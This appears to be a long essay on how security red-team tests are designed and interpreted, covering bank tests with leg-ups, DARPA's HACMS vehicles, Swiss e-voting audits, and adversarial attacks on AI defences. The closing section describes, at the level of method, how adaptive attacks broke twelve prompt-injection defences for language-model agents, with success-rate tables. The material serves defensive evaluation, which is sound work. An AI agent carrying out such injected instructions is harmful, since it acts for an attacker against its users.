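The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. In that time the team has to get into the firm's systems, move through them to the flags, and get out again. If the team is still trying to get in when the phase ends, the firm learns nothing about its inner defences.

To prevent this, a stuck team may receive help called a leg-up, such as a staff account, access to the internal network or a description of the target. The European Commission allows leg-ups only when the testers have no other reasonable option.

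The testers plan for leg-ups before they attack. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), they should state what each leg-up they may need consists of, who will grant it and by what deadline. This lets the control team provide the agreed help at once if the testers miss a milestone. The control team and the test managers can also approve unforeseen leg-ups.

A leg-up changes the team's knowledge or surface, so it begins a new phase. Suppose a red team spends five weeks trying to break into a bank, receives a staff laptop as a leg-up, and reaches the payment system a week later. As with the camera at the reservoir, the test has shown what someone with the laptop can do, but not how hard it is to get one. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

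P(get a foothold) × P(reach the flag, given the foothold).

If the first chance were 5% and the second 80%, the whole attack would succeed 4% of the time. The bank would still want to know about the 80%, because a different attacker might get the laptop by bribing an employee.

The reason for the leg-up matters too. The ECB guidance lists three: the team may be short of time, the team may not understand the business well enough, or the bank may have defended itself successfully. Only the last is clear evidence in the bank's favour. If the team ran out of time, its result is a censored observation, because it might have succeeded without help given another week.

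Leg-ups also affect what the test reveals about the blue team. The ECB tells control teams to prepare leg-ups so that they raise no alarm. A real break-in might have raised one, so a leg-up gives the blue team one fewer chance to notice the intruder.

The rules allow other changes during the attack that would spoil a strict comparison between phases. The control team may start repairing a critical weakness as soon as the testers find it. If the blue team detects the testers and the test can't otherwise continue, the two teams may work together in a purple-team exercise. That time counts towards the twelve-week minimum, so a test reported as lasting twelve weeks may have included less than twelve weeks of secret attack.

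#### What the reports must disclose

The European Commission requires the red team to deliver a report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The report must list every leg-up, the flags the team reached and missed, and the attack paths that worked and failed. The firm must list the leg-ups again in the summary it later submits to the authority. Readers can use both documents to separate what the team achieved alone from what it achieved with help, provided the testers recorded when and why they received that help.

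The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to say how sophisticated an attacker would need to be, a judgement that resembles a rating of attack potential. A team that imitated a foreign intelligence service might find that an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have carried out the same attack. The testers have no points table for this judgement, so two teams could easily disagree about the same attack.

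The authority finishes by issuing an attestation, a document confirming that the test took place under the rules. Under the European Commission rules, the attestation must give the dates, the functions in scope and the number of days of active attack, among other details. It doesn't have to mention leg-ups or whether the red team reached any flags, so someone who sees only the attestation can't tell whether the bank kept the attackers out.

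### Testing American weapons twice

The US defence department splits its cyber testing into two assessments. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether new equipment works in realistic use, described them in *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) and kept both in the 2018 revision.

The cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment comes first. Testers work openly with the people responsible for the system. They read its documents, interview staff, inspect equipment, run scanners and try to exploit what they find. They want a broad picture of the system's weaknesses in its working environment, and secrecy would slow them down.

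In the adversarial assessment, which comes next, a red team imitates a realistic enemy and attacks a military unit that is using the system. Red teams often attack from several starting positions, such as that of an outsider or an insider with an account. Evaluators record whether the unit keeps the attackers out, notices them, responds, and recovers what it needs for its mission. A weakness that looked serious in the cooperative assessment may matter little if the unit can work around it, while one that looked minor may stop the mission.

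The red team can use the findings of the cooperative assessment in place of some of the reconnaissance a real enemy would do. The findings serve the same purpose as the intelligence stage in a bank test, but they come from inside the system and are probably much better. The system's managers also receive the findings and can make repairs before the red team arrives.

Managers don't always fix the vulnerabilities that an assessment finds. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), describes one weapon system in which only 1 of 20 previously identified vulnerabilities had been fixed. The next test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Managers who have two such assessments learn as much about their repairs as about their original design.

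Repairs, the red team's different goal and the presence of defenders would each invalidate any comparison of the two assessments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is extending operational red-teaming to AI-enabled military systems through its SABER programme.

### How the three compare

| | Who sets the testers' access | Order of phases | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificates | The assurance level, which determines the documents that the developer must supply | One informed assessment, followed by an estimate of what an outsider would need | A pass or fail against an attacker of stated strength |
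| Bank tests | The bank's control team, with the authority's approval for leg-ups | Intelligence gathering, then a secret attack, then more access if the team gets stuck | Confidential findings and a repair plan, plus an attestation |
| Weapons tests | The test organisation, working with the system's managers | Open assessment, a chance for repairs, then an adversarial attack | A list of weaknesses, then the effects on a mission |

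All three give the testers substantial information early, so the people who wrote these rules evidently saw little value in having an expensive team spend time finding it. They differ much more over access. Only the bank test has a standard procedure for adding to the attack surface partway through, and testers get this help, called a leg-up, only if they have failed to break in without it. Comparing average results with and without leg-ups across many banks would therefore mislead, because the banks whose testers needed help would tend to be better defended.

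None of the three covers every combination of knowledge and surface with the same budget. They are designed to find weaknesses or support a decision about one system, which doesn't require researchers to work out how much each document or foothold contributed.

### The objection that rules measure compliance

Critics of formal testing argue that rules encourage organisations to produce the right documents instead of a secure system. Whatever level a product passed, a determined attacker may use a method that the evaluators never considered.

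Thomas Roche's *EUCLEAK* (2024) strengthens this objection. Roche found a weakness in the cryptographic software on security chips made by the German manufacturer Infineon. He could extract a secret key if he had physical access to a chip and the right measuring equipment. About 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels had missed the weakness over 14 years, even though the evaluators had far more inside information than most red teams get. Repeated evaluations of related products can share the same blind spot, so later evaluations may add little to the first.

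Defenders of certification can reply that a certificate records only that a qualified evaluator followed a known method and found no attack below a stated strength. It was never meant to rule out unknown attacks. Because the method is public, buyers in different countries can rely on the same result, and evaluators can add new attacks to later assessments. Without common rules, a developer could hire a weak team, give it three days, and advertise that nobody had broken in. This is a good argument for having rules, but it doesn't help buyers who mistake the certificate for a guarantee.

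The bank rules deal with the problem differently. The ECB describes its tests as snapshots from which firms should learn, and says they do not end in a "pass or fail". A bank that can't fail has less reason to steer its testers towards easy targets, and it must still submit a plan for repairing what they find. This probably makes the tests more revealing, but outsiders learn little from them, because the useful evidence stays in confidential reports and the attestation certifies little more than compliance.

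## Two case reports: the HACMS vehicles and Swiss e-voting

Banks keep their red-team reports confidential, but two other long-running programmes have published enough for outsiders to see what the testers knew, what they could attack and what they found. HACMS tested military vehicles, and Swiss Post tested an internet voting system. Both programmes could announce that attackers with the source code had failed to break in, but they also learned of weaknesses that those announcements left out.

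### HACMS: constant knowledge and a growing surface

DARPA ran HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hackers. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program does what its specification says. The most important verified program in HACMS was seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the other programs on a computer apart except where the designer has set up a channel between them.

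The three programme managers describe the tests in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017). In their threat model, the attacker could not touch the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code and how its designers had worked. They chose remote attacks because one attacker can repeat them against many vehicles over a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

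The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. The aircraft were a hobbyist's quadcopter, whose design anyone on the programme could inspect, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots. The researchers developed each technique on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied it to the helicopter. Other teams did the same with ground vehicles.

Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the red team. Its partner Assured Information Security carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University supplied software that finds flaws by mathematical analysis. The team's final report, Draper's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), describes how the attackers worked. They read the documents, watched the vehicle run, and then sketched how they would have built it under the same deadlines, to guess where the designers had taken shortcuts.

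#### The baseline

The red team first attacked the unmodified vehicles. It had six weeks, unrestricted access to them, and all the documentation and source code, and it found serious vulnerabilities in every one. In one demonstration, the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Fisher and colleagues were not surprised, since the manufacturer had probably worried more about owners losing control of the quadcopter than about attackers.

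Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that in 2013 the team also got far enough into the Little Bird helicopter to crash it or send it wherever they liked. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a later account of the programme, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attack.

#### Phase 1: attack by radio

HACMS then ran for three 18-month phases, and at the end of each phase the researchers handed rebuilt vehicles to the red team. In Phase 1, the researchers gave the quadcopter a new processor and operating system, and rewrote much of its software in a language that rules out memory errors, which attackers often exploit to take over a program. The rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code.

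The researchers also proved that the quadcopter as a whole was free of memory errors, that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any genuine message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The last proof covered only messages that arrived, so an attacker could still jam the radio.

The red team again had six weeks and full knowledge, this time to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. The rules excluded physical and hardware attacks. The team did not break in, and a DARPA specialist called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The aircraft was also slightly simpler than before, with only about 80% of its satellite navigation between waypoints working, so the team had slightly less to attack.

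#### Phase 2: control of a computer partition

Replacing all of a vehicle's software is rarely practical, so in Phase 2 the researchers put some unverified software back. They added a second computer to the quadcopter and used seL4 to divide it into two partitions. One held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground station, and the other ran Linux and a program for analysing camera images. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software in a similar way.

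The red team tried to break in remotely, and also received root access to the Linux partition, which let it run any program there as an administrator. Klein and colleagues write that this simulated an attacker who had already defeated the older software. The camera computer at the reservoir was the same kind of foothold, but the result here was different. After six weeks, the team had not broken in from outside, and from inside the partition it could neither get out nor disrupt either aircraft. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying.

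#### Phase 3: a bad mechanic and a bad camera

In Phase 3, the researchers added a geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The final demonstration involved two new attackers: a maintenance worker who loads malicious software and a supplier who delivers an infected camera. Fisher and colleagues report that neither could make the Little Bird leave the permitted area.

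Klein and colleagues describe the flight, which took place in Arizona in February 2017 with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer in mid-air. They compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. The original threat model had ruled out physical access to the vehicle, so the test widened the attack surface, although it still excluded attacks on the hardware itself.

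| Test | What the team knew | What it could attack | The vehicles | Result, according to the programme managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All documents and code | The vehicles, without restriction | Unmodified | Serious flaws in every vehicle |
| Phase 1 | The same | The radio link | Quadcopter largely rewritten | No break-in |
| Phase 2 | The same | The radio link, plus root access to the Linux partition | Rebuilt around seL4 | No break-in and no escape |
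| Phase 3 | The same | Malicious software loaded during maintenance or hidden in a camera | Geofence and more verified code added | Little Bird stayed in its zone |

### What the HACMS phases can separate

The red team had maximum formal access to information from the first day. Its understanding must still have grown, because the team spent nearly five years with the vehicles and, as Fisher notes in a shorter account, took part in design meetings. The attack surface grew too. But the researchers rebuilt the vehicles between phases, so the table does not show the same system facing progressively stronger attacks.

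The most informative comparison is between the baseline and Phase 1. The team took over the quadcopter by radio before the rewrite, but afterwards the same team could not repeat the attack or find a substitute. Practice cannot explain the change, since it should have made the attackers better. The baseline also confirmed that the team could break into an insecure vehicle, which is the sort of check that Carlini and colleagues recommend. But this was an easy check, and it did not show that the team could break into a well-defended vehicle.

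Phase 2 tested attacks from outside and inside on the same vehicle, but both failed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the foothold helped. The failure from inside is still the stronger result, because Klein and colleagues expected an ordinary Linux system to have vulnerabilities, and a skilled team that already controlled that system could not take control of the aircraft in six weeks.

Draper Laboratory reports that the red team collaborated regularly with the researchers whose work it was testing, who removed flaws as the team found them. This made the vehicles safer, but it also meant that by the final test the researchers had already dealt with many of the attacks this team was likely to think of. A second team with the same documents and no part in the earlier phases would have been a better test of whether other attacks would succeed.

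#### Why attack something proven secure?

According to DARPA's account, the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in the Linux partition. If that were literally true of the whole vehicle, six weeks of attack would not have been worth paying for.

Klein and colleagues, whose team built and verified seL4, claim less. They had proved that the kernel enforces isolation when set up correctly. For the program that sets it up, they had a proof about a precise model, but not yet about the code. The proofs about communication between components covered only one of the available methods. Part of the networking software was ordinary C code. They argued informally from these pieces to the security of the aircraft, and they say that the tools did not provide an overall proof of system security. The red team was to look for assumptions and connections that the researchers had missed.

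Isolation also leaves the permitted channels open. The camera partition has to send its results to the mission software, so an attacker who controls the partition can send false results. Klein and colleagues point out that the mission software must check what it receives.

The CompCert compiler had bugs even though it came with a proof that it correctly translates source code into instructions for a processor. Fisher and colleagues recount that researchers tested C compilers with many random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's description of the hardware. About six processor-years of testing found no incorrect translations in the verified part.

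### What the red team said remained

According to Fisher's shorter account, the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles in any test after the baseline. Draper Laboratory gives a more mixed account. It credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that the end-of-phase assessments uncovered many more vulnerabilities and that some remained at the end of the programme.

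Three kinds of weakness remained. First, some specifications did not capture what people wanted. One air vehicle broke its geofence, and the team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Second, there were weaknesses in communications. Third, engineers who were not experts in the verification tools could misuse them and overestimate their protection.

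The braking example shows how verified software can cause a crash. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the specification assumes a rate of 6 metres per second squared, while the vehicle manages only 4. At 12 metres per second, the software calculates that it needs 12 metres, but the vehicle needs 18. The software can follow its specification perfectly, brake 12 metres from a wall and hit it. An attacker only has to get the vehicle moving towards the wall at that speed.

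A rule that rejects messages without valid credentials can leave a similar gap. It does not stop a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later, because the recorded message has valid credentials. Draper Laboratory mentions a replay attack that its testers found by hand and that its mathematical tools could then rediscover.

#### How both accounts can be true

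Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Fisher and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw, and an exploit as an attack that uses one or more flaws to gain unauthorised access. The red team could therefore list vulnerabilities at the end of every phase without ever gaining unauthorised access.

Limits on scope also explain some of the remaining weaknesses. Draper Laboratory says that a decision early in the programme excluded many aspects of communications security, so the final systems had communications weaknesses "as an unsurprising result". The quadcopter analysis by Klein and colleagues also excluded jamming the radio and flooding the link to the ground station. An attacker in the field would not observe these limits. The managers' paper also concentrates on errors in writing software, whereas a wrong braking rate is an error in deciding what the software should do.

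The crash of the ground vehicle does not contradict Fisher's shorter account, which covers only the quadcopter and the helicopter. The geofence violation is harder to reconcile with it, because an aircraft that leaves its permitted area has been disrupted in any ordinary sense. Draper Laboratory doesn't name the aircraft, and another method could have succeeded where the two routes for malicious software tried in the Phase 3 demonstration failed. Even so, Fisher's statement holds only if "disrupt" means taking over the controls or stopping the flight software. The red team's report is the better guide on this point because its wording doesn't depend on such a narrow reading.

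Draper Laboratory leaves the details to separate assessment reports, so its summary does not give the number or severity of the flaws found in each phase. Draper also insists that the remaining problems do not undermine the programme's "revolutionary advances".

#### The "unhackable" drone

After HACMS ended, DARPA invited visitors at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, to attack the quadcopter. Nobody took it over, and Air Force Magazine reported that it had "turned out to be unhackable". DARPA itself says that the system has yet to be successfully hacked.

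The conference test gave the attackers control of the camera software, the same kind of foothold as in Phase 2. Unlike the earlier tests, it also brought in new people. But the organisers had disabled flight, partly to comply with safety rules, so nobody could look for a way past the geofence. The magazine gives no figures for how many people tried, how long they spent or how much they had read about the design. Their failure therefore adds little to the evidence from six weeks of work by a paid team with the source code.

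A video shown at the same event is more useful because it compares two designs from the same starting point. In it, a red team breaks into the camera of a quadcopter with conventional software, overwrites the encryption keys for its radio link and flies it away. With the verified design, control of the camera gave the team no further access. The video was a staged presentation, not an experiment.

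The programme's own evidence supports the claim that a skilled team with full documentation and control of the camera computer could not reach the flight controls in six weeks. That result is impressive, but "unhackable" is still wrong, because the camera software was easy to destroy, the communications had known weaknesses and an air vehicle had broken its geofence.

### The Swiss voting test of 2019

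The difference between breaking into a system and finding a flaw in it appeared again in Switzerland two years later, with much larger consequences. Swiss Post wanted approval for a new version of its internet voting system. The main new feature was universal verifiability, which lets independent checkers use mathematical proofs to confirm that the system counted the recorded votes correctly, without learning how anyone voted.

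Swiss Post released the system's source code, and from 25 February to 24 March 2019 anyone could attack a test copy. More than 3,000 hackers took part. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), such a test should also build expertise outside the small circle of specialists on whom e-voting depended, and public debate about it would show how well those involved in e-voting deal with mistakes.

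Swiss Post reported that nobody had broken into the e-voting system and that attempts to overload it had failed. The hackers submitted 173 findings, of which the Federal Chancellery, the cantons and Swiss Post confirmed 16, all in the lowest category, "Best Practice".

#### The flaw in the proof of the shuffle

On 12 March, while the test was still running, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* ("This is not a proof"; Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described a flaw that could let an insider change votes without being caught. The flaw was in the proofs that were supposed to make the count verifiable.

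Before the system decrypts the votes, several servers shuffle them in turn so that nobody can match a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes during the shuffle, so each server has to prove that it has only rearranged them. The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number in advance without showing it, and later opens the envelope to show that the number has not changed.

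In a common type of commitment, everyone knows two numbers *g* and *h*. To commit to *m*, the server picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*.

This works as long as nobody knows how *g* and *h* are related. Suppose a server knows that *h* = *g*². It commits to 3 using *r* = 5, which gives *g*³ × *g*¹⁰ = *g*¹³. Later it claims to have committed to 7 using *r* = 3. This gives *g*⁷ × *g*⁶, which is also *g*¹³, so the false claim passes the check. The secret relation is called a trapdoor, and anyone who knows it can open the commitment to any number.

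Lewis and colleagues showed that Swiss Post's system used commitments with a trapdoor. An authority that knew the trapdoor could alter votes and still produce a shuffle proof that the checkers would accept. The researchers gave two worked examples, including one in which the first server in the chain could substitute votes.

The hackers attacking the website could have tried for years without demonstrating this flaw, because exploiting it requires control of a shuffling server and knowledge of the trapdoor, which an outsider lacks. Reading the code was enough to find the flaw, as Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* confirms.

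#### From no intrusion to no election

Swiss Post replied that the flaw affected only the version under test, which nobody had used in a real vote, and not the older system then in use in four cantons. Near the end of the test, the same researchers announced another flaw. According to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*, it also concerned universal verifiability but would not have let anyone change votes unnoticed.

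The Federal Chancellery announced a review of how it licensed and certified voting systems. Swissinfo reported that Swiss Post's system was not available for the nationwide votes of 19 May because of "critical errors" found during the test. The Chancellery said it had no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier ballots. In July, Swiss Post abandoned the system, which also ruled it out for the federal elections in October.

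The official tally of 16 minor findings cannot include the errors that stopped the system, because all 16 were in the lowest category. Anyone who judged the test by that tally would have concluded that the system was ready for use. Officials nonetheless felt that the approach had worked, and Swissinfo quoted the view that it had been right to publish the code and hold a public test. The evidence for publishing the code is much stronger than the evidence for holding the test, because publication exposed the serious flaws, while four weeks of attacks on the running system produced only suggestions for better practice.

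### Opening the new system in steps

Swiss Post built a new system and disclosed it differently. Dauner (2026) says in *Ensuring greater security* that Swiss Post has published the security-related parts and documents since 2021 and offers up to 230,000 euros for a confirmed vulnerability. The rules of its bug bounty programme describe an iterative process shaped by comments from earlier participants. Outsiders can examine each release, discuss it with the developers, compile the code and run the whole voting system on their own computers.

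This is a kind of staging, since attackers learn more with each publication. It works well for repairing a design before an election, but the repairs make it hard to measure how much the extra documents help an attacker.

Officials also commission independent experts. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists four areas these experts have covered since July 2021: the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and an intrusion test. Swiss rules also require the cantons to offer a permanent bug bounty, which partly solves the problem of short test periods because a researcher can spend months on one idea.

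By 2022, outsiders had submitted about 130 analyses and findings on the published documents, according to Swiss Post's *E-Voting der Post geht in nächste Entwicklungsphase*. The researcher Ruben Santamarta submitted one of the more serious early reports. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) explains that a digital signature did not cover one of the keys it should have protected. In theory, an outside party could have introduced voting cards it controlled and used them to cast votes. Swiss Post rated the flaw "medium" and had already corrected it in a new release.

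Researchers kept submitting such reports. The updates for late 2022, early 2023 and summer 2023 cover 48 reports, of which 8 concerned cryptography and 20 concerned source code. In the summer of 2025, researchers submitted 103, but only 5 concerned source code and none concerned cryptography. Swiss Post rejected 84 of the 103. These figures fit two explanations equally well. Researchers may have already found most of the design flaws within their reach, or fewer cryptographers may have been looking by then.

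### Repeated attacks on the running system

Swiss Post has also continued to invite attacks on a copy of the live system.

| Year | Length | Recorded participation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 days | Over 3,000 hackers | 173 findings, 16 confirmed, all at the lowest level |
| 2022 | 26 days | About 3,400 hackers | Nobody got in |
| 2024 | 17 days | 6,923 IP addresses | 4 reports, 1 confirmed as low severity |
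| 2025 | 28 days | 2,600 IP addresses | 26 reports, 16 accepted as informative |
| 2026 | 19 days | 5,479 IP addresses | 85 reports, 6 confirmed: 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low |

The participation figures are a poor measure of how hard anyone tried. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, and one person can use several, or visit once and leave. Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post's e-voting system* reported the 6,923 addresses of 2024 as 7,000 ethical hackers. Swiss Post counted 60,000 attacks in 2022, but many thousands of automated probes may take less effort than one researcher studying the specification for a week.

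None of the 26 reports in 2025 concerned cryptography or source code. Swiss Post paid one reward, of 500 euros, according to its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025). A tester who had read the published specification noticed that the running system seemed to contradict it, because repeating an invalid login could block a voting card after five attempts. Swiss Post replied that it intended the card to be blocked, and that an attacker could not feasibly guess the code needed to block a stranger's card. It promised to clarify the specification.

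#### The 2026 round

In 2026, Swiss Post enlarged the attack surface for the first time in these tests. Dauner explains that it switched off the outermost layer of network protection for specialists who had registered in advance. This made the test less realistic, since a real attacker would face that layer, but it let the specialists examine what lay behind it. Everyone else attacked without registering.

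The test ran from 6 to 24 July. In Dauner (2026), *Hacker test passed*, Swiss Post reports that 20 selected testers used the extended access. Swiss Post confirmed six findings and paid about 38,000 francs for them. The most serious finding, rated "high", could have affected the availability of the voting server, but not the security of votes already cast. Nobody found a "critical" vulnerability or got into the digital ballot box.

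Removing the outer layer may explain why confirmed vulnerabilities rose from none the year before to six, but twice as many IP addresses took part as in 2025, and Swiss Post had also released new versions of the software. Dauner does not say how many of the six findings came from the 20 testers. If all six did, the outer layer may have been hiding faults from earlier participants, but if none did, the extra access may have made no difference. Swiss Post could help settle this by publishing the split, although the 20 were a selected group and may have been better testers than the rest.

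Dauner also writes that nobody has ever found a critical security gap in Swiss Post's e-voting system. That can be true only of the system Swiss Post has developed since 2019, because the Chancellery called the errors that stopped the previous system "critical".

### What code reading and live attack each found

People who read the Swiss code and documents found faults in the logic of the election: a shuffle proof that an insider could forge, and a signature that left out a key. People who attacked the running system mostly found faults in how it behaved under pressure or responded to odd requests. The 2026 finding rated "high" concerned the server's availability. Someone reading the code might miss such a problem, because it can depend on how the operators configured the machines.

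This doesn't prove that reading code is the better method. The readers had years and the attackers had weeks, the two groups probably had different skills, and the attackers could read the code too. But the two methods do test against different kinds of attackers, and a voting system has to withstand both. A public intrusion test covers only what a stranger can reach, while someone reading the code can consider what a dishonest server operator could do.

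Each method can also correct the other. Swiss Post's *New findings from the public verification* describes a report that the system might execute a cryptographic command twice, which could in some scenarios endanger the result or the secrecy of the vote. Swiss Post concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw because safeguards in the database and other software would block the duplicate, but it repaired the code anyway. The reader was right about the code, but the rest of the system apparently prevented the harm. An independent attempt to trigger the fault on a running copy would have been stronger evidence than Swiss Post's own analysis.

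Auditors working for the Federal Chancellery both read the source code and attack a running copy, and in January 2025 they also had 1,000 voting cards to use. In another audit that year, the Chancellery had them recheck their findings on repaired versions of the software, a direct test of which flaws the repairs had removed.

The latest published audit comes closest to holding knowledge constant while the attack surface grows. Orange Cyberdefense's *E-voting 1.5.3.2 Security Audit Report* (2026) describes 15 days of work in March 2026 with full access to the source code. The auditors considered three attackers: someone without a voting card, a voter with one, and someone operating the software that election staff use to manage voting data. They found no way in for the first two, and attributed this partly to a strict filter in front of the voting website.

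The auditors found one flaw that a dishonest or compromised operator could exploit. It would let the operator run any command on the election computer and block individual voting cards so that their owners couldn't vote. The auditors found no way to change or reveal votes, and they rated the risk as low because the attacker would already need a privileged position. They noticed the flaw while installing the system on their own machines, when a script failed and they read the code to find out why.

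## Experiments on AI defences with better-informed attackers

The HACMS red team and the Swiss auditors spent weeks on a single system, whereas researchers who study defences for AI models can attack a frozen copy thousands of times. They could therefore measure quite precisely how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence, but few have. Most published experiments compare a weak, uninformed attack with one that is better informed, better designed and better resourced all at once.

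### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

An attacker who can read an image classifier's weights can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. An attacking program nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. By 2018, designers routinely tested new defences against such programs, and some reported that the programs failed.

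Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers presenting them all claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences depended on gradient masking, which deprives the attacking program of a useful gradient but leaves the classifier just as easy to fool. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, under the attack conditions each paper had set.

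A classifier can mask its gradient by rounding the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacking program no direction to follow. Raising it to 0.46 would change the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5 and might change the label. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding and follow that instead. Other defences altered each picture at random, and Athalye and colleagues beat those by averaging the gradient over many random alterations.

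One team had reported that its randomised classifier still labelled 32.8% of pictures correctly under the strongest attack the team tried, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". An attack that used averaging reduced the figure to 0%. Another team had combined a step similar to rounding with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, and claimed 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, so the extra step had weakened the classifier.

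Athalye and colleagues recommended that researchers list exactly what the attacker knows, because people used "white-box" and "grey-box" to mean different things. They also recommended attacking each defence with a method designed after the defence was final, and doing so again if the defence later changed. They listed five warning signs of gradient masking, some of which Carlini and colleagues later built into their checks. Other researchers began to treat these signs as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients.

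### Adaptive tests that were too weak

An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked 13 recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke every one, although almost all had already been through adaptive tests.

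The designers who ran the original tests knew as much about their defences as the attackers in the new tests did, but they used that knowledge less well. Some took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and didn't adapt it to their own. Others gave their attacking program a goal that didn't match breaking the defence, so even a perfect search would have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

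Both tests estimated the same V, the success rate of the best possible attack, and the designers' own estimates were far too low. A test can therefore be weak even when the attacker has full knowledge. Designers may also try less hard than outsiders to break their own work, although the study did not measure this.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. Earlier papers had usually shown only the attack that finally worked. Theirs also described their first guesses and how they refined them, so that others could learn the method. They sent their results to the designers of all 13 defences. One team didn't reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

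Defending models against adversarial images remains an unsolved problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large models.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that researchers working on language models had forgotten these lessons. Most tested a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attacking program with little computing power. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and others had already bypassed eight defences against prompt injection, each more than half the time.

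Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate gradients. A black-box attacker "with logits" can only send inputs, but sees the scores the model gives to each possible next word. The most restricted attacker sees only the finished text. The researchers give all three plenty of computing power, because they don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

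The researchers did not test every defence at every level of access, but chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. One method trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and another had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. The study is therefore strong evidence that the defences fail, but mostly can't show how much each level of access contributes to an attack's success.

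Of the 12 defences, three add instructions to the model's prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. Seven went through the same test on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work and some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The table shows how often the agent carried out those instructions.

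| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
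| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist prompt injection, had a published attack success rate of 2%, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. The attacks succeeded every time against two other retrained models, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. Data Sentinel, the other hidden check, had missed almost no attacks according to its designers, but it missed all the new ones.

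The zeros for GPT-5 Mini show the danger of relying on fixed attacks. A test with only the fixed attack would have given the model a perfect score with any of the defences or with none.

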